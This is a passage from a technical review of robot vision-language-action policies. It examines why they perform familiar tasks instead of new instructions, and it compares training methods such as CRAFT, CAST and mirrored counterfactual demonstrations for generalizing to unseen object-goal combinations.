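Researchers could also fine-tune two copies of the same model on different halves of a grid of combinations and test both on the whole grid. Both copies would have the same pretraining, so if each succeeded on its own half and failed on the other, the difference would have to come from fine-tuning. Emukpere and colleagues' design provides some of this control within a single policy, because each object had its own pair of held-out regions. A general preference for one side of the table, for example, could not easily explain why the policy reached every object in its trained regions and almost none in their held-out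 regions.

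## Tests of why a policy selects a familiar goal

A policy that carries out a familiar task instead of the requested one could have selected it in at least three ways. It may infer the task from the scene and make little use of the instruction. It may use the instruction to retrieve a behaviour from training, whether or not that behaviour suits the current scene. Or it may track one attribute of the goal, such as colour, and ignore the rest. These causes can produce errors that look identical. Suppose the soup was on the left in training but has swapped places with the milk, and a robot told to "pick up the soup" reaches for the milk. It may have recognised the table and reached where it always does, or it may have linked the word "soup" to the position on the left.

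### Inferring the task from the scene

Robot demonstrations often show only one task in each scene, so a policy that recognises the scene does not need the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a policy performs without instructions by training a VLA on camera images alone. On 24 tabletop tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboCasa, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

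When the experiment was repeated on LIBERO, the policy without instructions did about as well as the standard model on the Object suite and 6 to 8 points worse on Spatial and Long. On Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, its success rate was 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the standard model. A policy that always did the same task would score 10%.

The third experiment by Lian and colleagues used two large collections of recordings from real robots. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the policy trained without instructions succeeded in almost no trials. They consider this their key evidence that standard training produces a shortcut that relies on the scene. But the standard model, which was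 trained with instructions, succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv trials, and it should have failed too if it had learned only the same shortcut.

They explain the shortcut with an inequality from information theory. Let v be the camera view, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the action carries about the instruction, beyond what the view already reveals, is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

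where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every scene has only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Lian and colleagues conclude that one-task scenes prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The inequality supports a weaker conclusion, which is that such data do not require the model to use the instruction. A policy that relied on the instruction could fit the data equally well.

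Training without instructions therefore shows what the data allow, but not what an ordinary policy does. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an ordinary policy by training VLAs with instructions and removing the instruction only at test time. The table shows their results alongside those of Lian and colleagues. With instructions, all four models succeeded in at least 85% of trials in every suite.

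| LIBERO suite | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed | π0, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction when the scene identifies the task. The lower scores of π0.5 and π0 are harder to interpret, because an empty instruction is unfamiliar and may disrupt a policy that could have recognised the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both react strongly to empty instructions, but hardly at all to rewording or to instructions that name absent objects. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), SmolVLA failed all 500 trials without an instruction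 on the Object suite, where the scene alone identifies the task. A high score without instructions is therefore good evidence that a policy can work from the scene, but a low score is weak evidence that it cannot.

Fang and colleagues also gave the policies different, feasible instructions in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the object from the original task in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. In one group of these tasks, they also removed the original object from the table. Averaged over three models, the robot then touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%.

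Removing the familiar object is a causal test, because the instruction stayed the same and only the scene changed. It shows that the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from the requested one. Some of the improvement may have come from having one fewer wrong object to touch, which the researchers could check by removing an unrelated object instead.

### Retrieving the nearest instruction

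The scene cannot explain why changed instructions in the Goal suite often made π0.5 switch from one familiar task to another, since all ten tasks share that scene. Chen and colleagues describe such cases with a lookup model. The policy compares the instruction ℓ with the demonstrated instructions ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and selects the nearest:

k(ℓ) = argmin_j d( f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j) ).

Here f turns an instruction into a vector and d measures the distance between two vectors. The policy then performs the behaviour demonstrated for instruction k(ℓ). A grounded policy would instead identify the object the instruction refers to, find it in the current scene, and move accordingly.

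Imitation training cannot distinguish a grounded policy from a lookup policy if all the demonstrations of an instruction look alike. Suppose the soup can always stands about 30 cm from the left edge of the table, varying by 1 cm or so. A grounded policy reaches for the can wherever it is, while a lookup policy always reaches for the 30 cm mark. The lookup policy's average squared error is only about 1 cm², and more demonstrations of the same kind would not raise it. If the can were at 50 cm, the lookup policy's squared error would be 400 cm². If half of the demonstrations had the can there, the best fixed target would be 40 cm, with an average squared error of about 100 cm², and training would strongly favor the grounded policy.

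Chen and colleagues make the same argument for the loss that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 use, which is called flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise a₀,

a_t = (1 − t) a₀ + t a,

for t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference a − a₀. The squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average

E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ ],

where s is the scene. If k(ℓ) already determines the demonstrated movement almost exactly, replacing s and ℓ with k(ℓ) hardly changes this average. A lookup policy can then achieve nearly the lowest possible loss without using the scene to decide where to go.

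The lookup model also predicts that policies will mishandle negation, because the demonstrated instruction closest to "do not pick up the bowl" is probably "pick up the bowl". When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of familiar instructions, π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials. But a policy that chose its task from the scene instead of the instruction would have done the same, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

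Chen and colleagues present lookup as an idealization. In their earlier trials, the robot's hand adjusted to a 10 cm shift, so the policy does not simply replay a fixed path. A more serious weakness is that the formula does not specify the distance d, so a suitable choice of d can explain almost any switch between familiar tasks after the fact. To test the model, researchers need to measure d inside the policy.

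### Reading and replacing the internal state

Chen and colleagues examined 45 Goal trials in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to carry out a different trained task. They computed the vectors that π0.5's action expert receives for the changed instruction and for each of the ten trained instructions, always with the same camera image. They then ranked the trained instructions by the distance between their vectors and those for the changed instruction.

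The task that the robot had carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 trials and in the top three in 43. Random ranking would put it first in four or five. Ranking the instructions by word overlap put it first in 22, so the vectors contain information about the robot's choice that the wording alone does not. In a control that mixed vectors from different scenes, the task ranked first in 7. But in all 45 trials the robot switched to another trained task, so the result is weak evidence about the more common failure, in which it repeats the original task.

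Such a readout is correlational, so it shows that information is present in the policy but not that the policy acts on it. Grant and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from a policy's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour barely depended on the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) likewise found that the requested target could still be recovered from policies that often failed to go to it.

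To test for a causal effect, Chen and colleagues replaced the vectors while the robot was moving. They used 50 pairs of tasks from the Object suite in which the first task's scene also contained the second task's object. The robot worked in the first scene with the first instruction, but at every step the action expert received vectors computed from the second task's instruction and opening image. The table shows the results of four trials per pair.

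| Measure | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the second task's object | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| The same, without replacement | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the first task, without replacement | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Completed the first task, with replacement | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the second task, with replacement | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

These vectors therefore influence where the arm goes. The effect was often all or nothing. For π0.5, 25 pairs redirected the arm in all four trials and 21 in none. The arm completed none of the second tasks, plausibly because the replacement vectors described the opening image of another scene and never changed as the arm moved. Without a completed second task, the experiment does not show that the policy retrieves a complete stored behaviour.

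This experiment also does not separate the effect of the instruction from that of the scene, because the vectors came from both. Chen and colleagues separated the two in recordings from a real robot by replacing only the part computed from the words or the part computed from the images. Replacing the words redirected the predicted movement towards the other task in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing the images did so in about one fifth. This supports the retrieval explanation, although the robot did not carry out the predicted movements.

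Grant and colleagues intervened later in the computation, recording activity near the end of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserting it at every step of another. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, while random activity of the same strength had no such effect. On a real arm, inserted activity produced the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with none of 49 without it. When they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials.

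They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. However, activity so close to the output may already specify the movement, so inserting it would reproduce the recorded path regardless of how the policy had chosen that path. Without the insertion, the same arm went to the displaced object. Chen and colleagues' replacement is better evidence about how a policy selects its target because it acts before the action expert has computed a movement.

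### Following one attribute

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, so it seemed to follow colour and ignore shape. The objects were placed randomly, so the agent could not have used position.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which makes the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore often have chosen the gem because it was the only object it could see. The researchers built a simpler 5 × 5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. This cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent, so they could train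 more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as did most of the next hundred. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. These agents had all trained in the same way on a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and its training mazes.

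The explanation is that a computer stores an image as red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full strength in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Against a black background, the channel it uses affects what it can detect at test time.

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
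|---|---|---|
| Red | both visible | only the gem visible |
| Green | only the gem visible | both visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel will choose the yellow gem over a red line and appear to prefer colour to shape. It may then choose a green line over the gem and appear to prefer shape. In both cases it may be looking for a strong signal in one channel, and training did not favour one channel over the other.

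To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 agents a red line and a green line, and the agents split roughly evenly. Across agents, the choice between these lines correlated with how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but it left much of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. The researchers could not explain why agents trained on a red line, which is visible only in the red channel, also split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

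The behaviour of these agents shows that when two attributes always occur together in training, which one an agent follows can depend on chance. It cannot show that a policy disregards part of an instruction, because none of the agents received a goal as an input.

The same ambiguity can occur in instructions. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, every instruction names the same black bowl, so the demonstrations fit a policy that ignores the object's name just as well as one that uses it. When Chen and colleagues changed the name, π0.5 usually still picked up the bowl. They trained another version on scenes in which the destinations' locations varied but the object named in the instruction did not. When the instruction named a new destination, this version completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the standard model. When the instruction named a new object, both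 versions still picked up the bowl.

The maze results are also a reason for caution when comparing released robot policies. Yang and colleagues found that π0.5 tended to ignore the destination and π0 tended to ignore the object, but they tested only one released version of each. Retraining with another seed might change which attribute a policy ignores. Chen and colleagues trained their standard π0.5 with three seeds, and the standard deviation of its success rate after objects swapped places was at most 7.3 points in any suite. Success rates therefore seem fairly stable across seeds, but policies with equal success rates can still make different mistakes.

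### How the explanations fit together

Attribute tracking and lookup can describe the same policy. If the destination word barely affects the distance between two instructions, the nearest demonstrated instruction will often have the right object but the wrong destination. This is π0.5's usual error in Yang and colleagues' test, and it fits both descriptions.

Most tests do not separate scene inference from lookup. When a researcher changes one word of an instruction, the nearest training instruction is often still the original one, which is also the scene's original task, so both predict the same behavior. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two in five scenes from the Object suite. They left each scene unchanged but gave the full training instruction for another object in it, one that had stood somewhere else when it was the target in training. They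 then recorded where the gripper first closed. A policy that follows the scene should go where the original task would take it, a lookup policy to where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations, and a grounded policy to where that object is now.

| Model | Place of the scene's task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
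| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

Scene inference and retrieval therefore both occur, and their importance depends on the model. SmolVLA and π0.5 showed some of each. The three π models followed the instructions even though the scene identifies the task in this suite, which contradicts the idea that one-task scenes prevent a policy from learning to use instructions.

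A policy can also combine retrieval with some grounding. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert directly or through the image vectors, which have absorbed information from the words and can mark where the named object is. Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one and ran 200 trials with each combination of the two routes open or blocked. The robot reached the requested object in 29 trials with both routes open, none with only the image route blocked, 64 with only the direct route blocked, and 4 with both blocked.

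This is stronger evidence than a readout, because it shows that each route changes the robot's choice. The image route helps the robot find the object, and the direct route sends it back to the old place. Blocking part of a network can itself impair the robot, but with the direct route blocked, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. In those scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so imitation training creates little pressure to weaken either one.

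The same intervention did not help π0, which never reached the moved object, whichever route was blocked. Attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and 0.8 times in π0. It seems that π0.5 often locates the object but goes elsewhere, while π0 fails to locate it. The cause can also vary between objects within one model. Suppressing the direct route improved π0.5's reaching for the soup and the butter, but not for the barbecue sauce, for which attention from the name hardly favored the right object.

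## Training methods that target unseen combinations

During training, a policy can often succeed by relying on the scene or the instruction alone. If every scene comes with one instruction, the policy can infer the task from the scene, and if every instruction comes with one layout, it can repeat a memorized movement. Researchers try to remove these shortcuts by training on counterfactual pairs, two examples that share either the scene or the instruction and differ in the other.

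| What stays the same | One case | Its counterpart | Rule that no longer fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | (s, ℓ, a) | (s, ℓ′, a′) | Choose the movement from the scene alone |
| Instruction | (s, ℓ, a) | (s′, ℓ, a′) | Choose the movement from the instruction alone |

Finding a′ is the hard part. If nobody demonstrated the new instruction in that scene, the data contain no movement to copy, and researchers want to avoid demonstrating every combination.

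### Several instructions for one scene

One solution is to generate the missing movement. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, did this for a wheeled robot and a robot arm. For the wheeled robot, the method has three steps:

1. At points where a recorded robot changed course, a vision-language model looks at the camera image and proposes another instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with a simple command, such as "turn right".
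2. A small policy that knows only six such commands produces a short movement for the command.
3. The new policy trains on the image, the new instruction and this movement.

The small policy is easy to train because "turn right" means nearly the same thing in any scene. Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on how much the movement a reveals about the instruction ℓ, beyond what the image o already shows:

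I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o),

where c is the simple command and H measures uncertainty in bits. If the recorded robots always drove straight on at some point in a corridor, the right-hand side is zero. Adding three equally common alternatives, each with its own instruction, raises it to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction can then no longer fit the data.

Human judges rated only about 70% of the new instructions as accurate, but training on them roughly doubled the success rate in navigation, and in manipulation when other objects were on the table. When there were no other objects, the new data made little difference to the arm's performance, as one would expect when the scene already identifies the task. Glossop and colleagues did not hold out particular combinations, so their results show better instruction-following in general.

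In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to instructions that change while the robot is moving. On LIBERO's Goal suite, π0.5 completed the new task in about 40% of these trials, compared with over 90% when the instruction stayed the same. They used motion planning to connect the path of one task to that of another and trained on the result, which raised success by about 10 percentage points. The policy had been trained on every task in this test, so its failures were in switching between them.

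Researchers can also collect real demonstrations of the new instructions. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. They then trained it on demonstrations of some of the new tasks and tested it on those same tasks.

| New tasks in training | Original tasks in training | Success before | Success after |
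|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The policy still failed at most of these combinations after they were included in training. The version trained on the 40 original tasks and 16 of the 59 new ones scored 20.4% on all 59, slightly below the original model. A few extra demonstrations may therefore not fix the problem. However, Hou and Zhao fine-tuned with LoRA on one graphics card, in batches of eight examples, and ran only five or ten trials per task. Wang and colleagues had much better results when they added a single demonstration of each of their 64 goals, so the training set-up may explain part of the failure.

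### Borrowing the movement from another demonstration

CRAFT, a method from Yang and colleagues, relies on the robot having already performed each step of a held-out combination as part of some other task. It uses no generated movements or new demonstrations. For example, the robot has picked up the blue cube and has placed the green cube on the green plate, but it has never been shown putting the blue cube on the green plate.

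The robot can't copy a movement it has already learned, because reaching the green plate takes a different path from each starting point. CRAFT therefore separates what the robot should do now from where everything is. It adds two sets of learned query vectors to the vision-language model. The skill queries read the image and the instruction and produce a skill code, which should represent the current step, such as "place on the green plate". The state queries read only the image and produce a state code. The action expert receives only these two codes.

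Training requires a label for the step each frame shows. The order of the steps is fixed and the instruction names the objects, so a vision-language model only has to find the frame where the cube starts to move with the gripper.

A contrastive loss then makes the skill codes reusable. For training frame i, let u_i be the output that the action expert should produce. CRAFT replaces the frame's skill code with the code from frame j, keeps everything else fixed, and scores the resulting output v:

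score(i, j) = −‖v(state_i, skill_j) − u_i‖² / σ_i,

where σ_i adjusts for the size of the movement. The score should be high if j comes from another demonstration of the same step (call it p), and low if j shows the same operation on a different object (call these n). The loss is

L_skill = −log [ e^{score(i,p)/τ} / ( e^{score(i,p)/τ} + Σ_n e^{score(i,n)/τ} ) ],

with τ = 0.1 and three frames of the second kind. If all four codes work equally well, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the scaled error is 0.1 with the matching code and 0.5 with each of the others, the loss falls to about 0.05.

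The last part of the method trains on instructions that nobody demonstrated. For example, CRAFT takes a frame in which the robot is carrying the blue cube to the blue plate and changes the instruction to "pick the blue cube and place it on the green plate". It computes a skill code from this image and the new instruction. It then inserts the code into a frame from a real demonstration in which the robot was placing the green cube on the green plate, and trains the code to produce the movement recorded there. The target is a real movement that fits the image it came from, so nobody has to work out how the arm should move in the original frame.

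Sometimes the new instruction changes only a later step. For example, if it changes the plate from blue to green while the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, the robot should keep reaching, so the training target is the movement recorded for that frame. Both kinds of example train the skill code without changing the action expert's weights.

### Results and ablation

Yang and colleagues tested CRAFT on the cube-and-plate task, with four of the 16 pairings demonstrated, and on a three-step task in which the robot also presses a button. Each object in the three-step task comes in two colours, which gives eight combinations. The demonstrations cover all-red and all-blue, leaving six for the test. The table gives success on the held-out combinations. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the four other methods tried for that model.

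| Task and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best alternative | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and plate, π0.5 | 8.4% | 66.5% | 84.2% |
| Cube and plate, π0 | 2.8% | 12.7% | 64.3% |
| Cube and plate, GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 13.1% | 72.1% |
| Three steps, π0.5 | 0.7% | 21.8% | 62.6% |
| Three steps, π0 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 40.7% |
| Three steps, GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 31.9% |

CRAFT kept success on the demonstrated combinations at 94% or higher. On the real robot, it succeeded in 43 of 60 held-out trials, compared with 9 of 60 for ordinary fine-tuning.

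The 66.5% comes from a guidance method that Fang and colleagues designed. It trains a second policy without instructions and exaggerates the difference between the two:

movement = scene-only + ω (with instruction − scene-only).

Suppose the scene-only policy would move the hand 10 cm to the left, the ordinary policy would move it 7 cm to the left, and ω is 5. The robot then moves its hand 5 cm to the right. Guidance raised the score of π0.5, fine-tuned with LoRA, from 46.3% to 66.5%. The scores of π0 and GR00T never rose above 7%, presumably because instructions changed their movements too little for guidance to have much to exaggerate.

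Another alternative trained the policy on single steps and then gave it one step at a time. It reached only 25.7% with π0.5 on the cube-and-plate task, even though the policy never had to interpret a whole combination. In training, a blue cube in the gripper had always gone to the blue plate, and the policy may have kept following that pattern when told to use another plate.

Removing parts of CRAFT in an ablation shows which ones produce its gain. Every version below has the separate skill and state codes.

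| Added training losses | π0.5, held-out pairings | GR00T N1.7, held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Reusable skill codes | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Reusable codes, new instructions that keep the current step | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Reusable codes, new instructions that change the current step | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| All three | 84.2% | 72.1% |

Reusable skill codes barely help by themselves. The codes may be well organised for the four demonstrated instructions, but the model hasn't been trained to produce the right code for a new one. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a better goal code made little difference on average until they also changed the networks that take it as input.

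A possible reason why both kinds of new instruction are necessary is that a policy trained only on instructions that change the current step learns that an unfamiliar combination means "do something other than what the image shows". In the test, the robot starts towards the correct cube, but a policy with this habit would turn away once the image showed the robot reaching for it.

The scores are probably somewhat too high because of two choices in the evaluation. For every method, Yang and colleagues saved several versions of the policy during training and reported the one that succeeded most often on the held-out combinations, using the same trials to select the version and to compute its final score. They also trained each policy only once. These choices could not plausibly explain a rise from 8% to 84%, but they could explain smaller differences.

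Success also varied widely between combinations. With the red cube and the green plate, π0.5 succeeded in 90.7% of trials and GR00T in 30.7%. In the three-step task, GR00T succeeded mainly on the two of the six held-out combinations where the plate and button had the same colour. GR00T seems to have learned to choose the cube independently while still treating the plate and button as a unit.

### One instruction in several scenes

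Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach with Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), which keeps the instruction and changes the layout. They designed it this way because they concluded that policies can use an instruction to retrieve a familiar movement regardless of whether it suits the scene.

In simulation, they make the new layouts by mirroring old ones. If the soup stood on the left, it now stands on the right, and they mirror the path of the robot's hand as well. The robot's base stays where it was, so the arm has to reach the mirrored points with different joint angles. A controller therefore replays the path in the new scene, and the researchers keep only the replays that complete the task. Training then places each demonstration and its mirrored counterpart in the same update and adds their ordinary imitation losses:

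L = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′).

Chen and colleagues measured the effects of the new demonstrations and the paired updates separately. The table shows π0.5's success after two objects swapped places, averaged over three training runs.

| LIBERO suite | Original demonstrations | Mirrored ones added | Mirrored ones added, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
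| Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Average | 36.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% |

The data account for about 20 of the 23 points gained. None of the test layouts closely matched a mirrored training layout, so the policy was not just repeating arrangements it had practised.

The benefit was smaller when the instruction asked for a new task. Average success rose from 21% to 30% with the mirrored data alone, and to 28% when paired training was added. This fits how the data were built, since mirroring changes where things are but never which object an instruction names. The effect also depends on the model. GR00T's success after a swap rose from 1.2% to 38.2% on Spatial, but only from 0% to 7% on Object.

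Further practice on the original tasks did not have the same effect. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary π0.5 with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the training tasks. Its training success rate rose from about 80% to 88%, but its scores on swapped layouts and new tasks changed by less than four points.

### When a mirrored scene looks the same

The first attempt at ECT on the Object suite, which mirrored each scene front to back, reduced success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. With left-right mirroring, success was 93%.

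The front-back mirror changed where the robot had to reach, but the most noticeable objects remained in similar parts of the camera image. The policy therefore had to learn two different movements for nearly the same image and the same instruction. A policy that predicts the average would reach between the two places. π0.5 can represent both movements, but its input would give it little basis for selecting one. When Chen and colleagues also shifted the mirrored objects so that they appeared in different parts of the image, ordinary success was 97%.

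The policy should need both the instruction and the image to choose the movement, and the two together must be sufficient. Adding variety that the camera cannot resolve removes a rule that worked without giving the policy a better one. Visible differences were not enough either, since in these early runs on a single suite, success after a swap stayed below 8% for every construction that preserved ordinary success.

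### Paired training on existing and physical demonstrations

Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. CALVIN is a simulated benchmark with a drawer, a slider, a switch and a button, whose positions differ between scenes. The robot trains on three scenes and is tested on completing five tasks in a row in a fourth. Chen and colleagues paired demonstrations that had the same instruction but came from different scenes. The share of sequences that the π0.5 model completed rose from 58% to 76% with no new data.

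All of that gain came from the paired updates, which had added less than three points on average in LIBERO. The contrast is partly due to the scoring, because small improvements compound over five tasks. Success on the first task rose only from 89% to 95%. The researchers trained one model for each condition and have not established why pairing helps. Their procedure also changes the balance of examples in each update and gives both halves of a pair the same random noise.

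The real robot, trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials when the objects and the box were in new positions. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and training in pairs raised it to 35. The difference between 30 and 35 could easily be chance, but the improvement from using four layouts could not.

### Which combinations to demonstrate

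The choice of combinations matters even without counterfactual training. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several ways of choosing them. They counted effort as the number of changes a person has to make to the scene, such as replacing the object or raising the table. For two attributes with four values each, their main strategies look like this:

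| Strategy | Procedure | Cells covered, of 16 | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Change both attributes every time | 4 | No |
| L | Change one attribute at a time from a fixed starting combination | 7 | Yes |
| Stair | Change the attributes in turn, keeping each change | 7 | Yes |

The last column is based on the connectivity condition for additive rules. The four matching cube-and-plate pairs form a Diagonal design, and adding the three cells that connect them makes it a Stair. L and Stair both use seven combinations, the fewest that can meet the condition.

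In simulation, Gao and colleagues varied pairs of attributes with ten values each. All three strategies needed only about 20 changes to the scene and did nearly as well as covering all 100 combinations. Diagonal did well despite its unconnected cells, probably because many of the attributes, such as the texture of the table, should not affect the movement. When five attributes varied together, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

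They then trained a real robot to put a fork in a container, varying the type and position of the fork, the type of container, and the height and texture of the table. The L strategy used 16 of the 1,024 combinations, with ten demonstrations of each. The policy was also trained on BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot recordings. It succeeded on 59 of 90 new pairings of attribute values. Without the earlier recordings it succeeded on 28, and a policy trained with the recordings but on demonstrations of only one combination succeeded on 22. In this case, the higher success rate required both prior data and deliberate variation.

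Attributes that change how the robot must move were the hardest to combine. The robot succeeded on 8 of 9 new pairings of fork type with table texture, but on only 2 of 9 new pairings of fork position with table height, which required a grasp it had never made. In two unfamiliar kitchens, a policy trained with Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for one trained with L and 1 for one trained without variation.

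The task was always to put the fork in the container, so these trials mainly test whether a skill works in new conditions, not whether the robot chooses the right goal. Still, the results suggest comparing CRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning on a Stair design for the cubes and plates, which nobody has done. The design's three extra pairs would take 150 more demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of adding goals levelled off at about eight of 16, so those demonstrations might bring ordinary fine-tuning close to CRAFT's results. CRAFT would have a larger advantage with many attributes, or where demonstrations are hard to collect.

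### What CRAFT has to know in advance

CRAFT succeeds with four combinations for the cubes and plates, where an additive rule needs seven, and with two for the three-step task, where an additive rule needs four. It can do so because the researchers supply step labels, which specify that the cube's name governs the movement during picking and the plate's name governs it during placing. The labels take little effort to provide here, but without them the four matching pairs don't show which name governs which step.

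The method also assumes that every task has the same steps in the same order, and that the demonstrations include each step with each object. It could not learn to press the button first, or to place a cube on a plate that no demonstration had used. It further assumes that later steps don't affect the current one. This holds for cubes, but a person picks up a cup differently to drink from it than to put it upside down on a rack. CRAFT would train the robot to use the same grasp for both.

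### Which parts of the test are still new

CRAFT's training includes instructions for combinations that nobody demonstrated. While the robot reaches for the blue cube in a demonstration, the method can replace the instruction with any of the 12 held-out ones, so every test instruction can appear during training. Three of these replacements change only the plate, and nine change the cube. However, training never includes the movement for a complete held-out combination or the camera images along the way, such as a blue cube hovering over a green plate.

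Other methods leave more or less of the test unseen. Peng, Lu and Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, generate full demonstrations of the new combinations. They first compute a vector for each trained task, T₁ and T₂, by averaging the policy's internal states at the words of the instruction. While the robot moves, they add

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

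to those internal states, with α rising from 0 to 1. This pushes the policy towards the first task at the start and towards the second at the end, so it may pick up the object from one and take it to the destination from the other. The researchers keep the 30 to 40 successful attempts for each new combination and train on them. Success on the new combinations in two LIBERO suites rose by 52.7 and 49.0 percentage points.

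Once these combinations are used for training, a high score on them no longer measures generalization. It is more informative that the original policy could perform them when the researchers steered it. The policy could already make the required movements, but the instruction alone did not produce them in the right order.

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a method that requires no retraining. A separate module finds the named object, and the system guides the robot's hand to a nearby position similar to those in the demonstrations. The unchanged policy then takes over. This raised success on new combinations by up to 56.8 points in simulation and 75.0 on a real robot. Because the policy no longer chooses the target alone, the improvement does not mean that the policy has learned to interpret new goals.

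| Method | Test instruction occurs in training | Full movement for the test case occurs in training |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance with a scene-only policy | No | No |
| *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* | No | No |
| ECT, objects swapped | Yes, in other layouts | No |
| CRAFT | Yes | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

CRAFT thus turns held-out combinations into partly trained ones. It resembles the agent that practised goals it had made up, except that CRAFT never attempts the new goals during training. Its results are still evidence of recombination, because the policy must perform a sequence of movements that no demonstration contains, but they do not show that the policy can interpret a combination it has never seen described in words.

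Researchers could test that by letting CRAFT use six of the 12 undemonstrated instructions in training and reporting success on the other six separately. If the policy did equally well on both groups, the skill codes would have captured a general rule for reading instructions. If it succeeded only on the six used in training, CRAFT would need a list of goals in advance. A factory with a fixed set of parts could easily write such a list, since the method needs only the sentences, but a household robot's owner could give instructions that are not on it.
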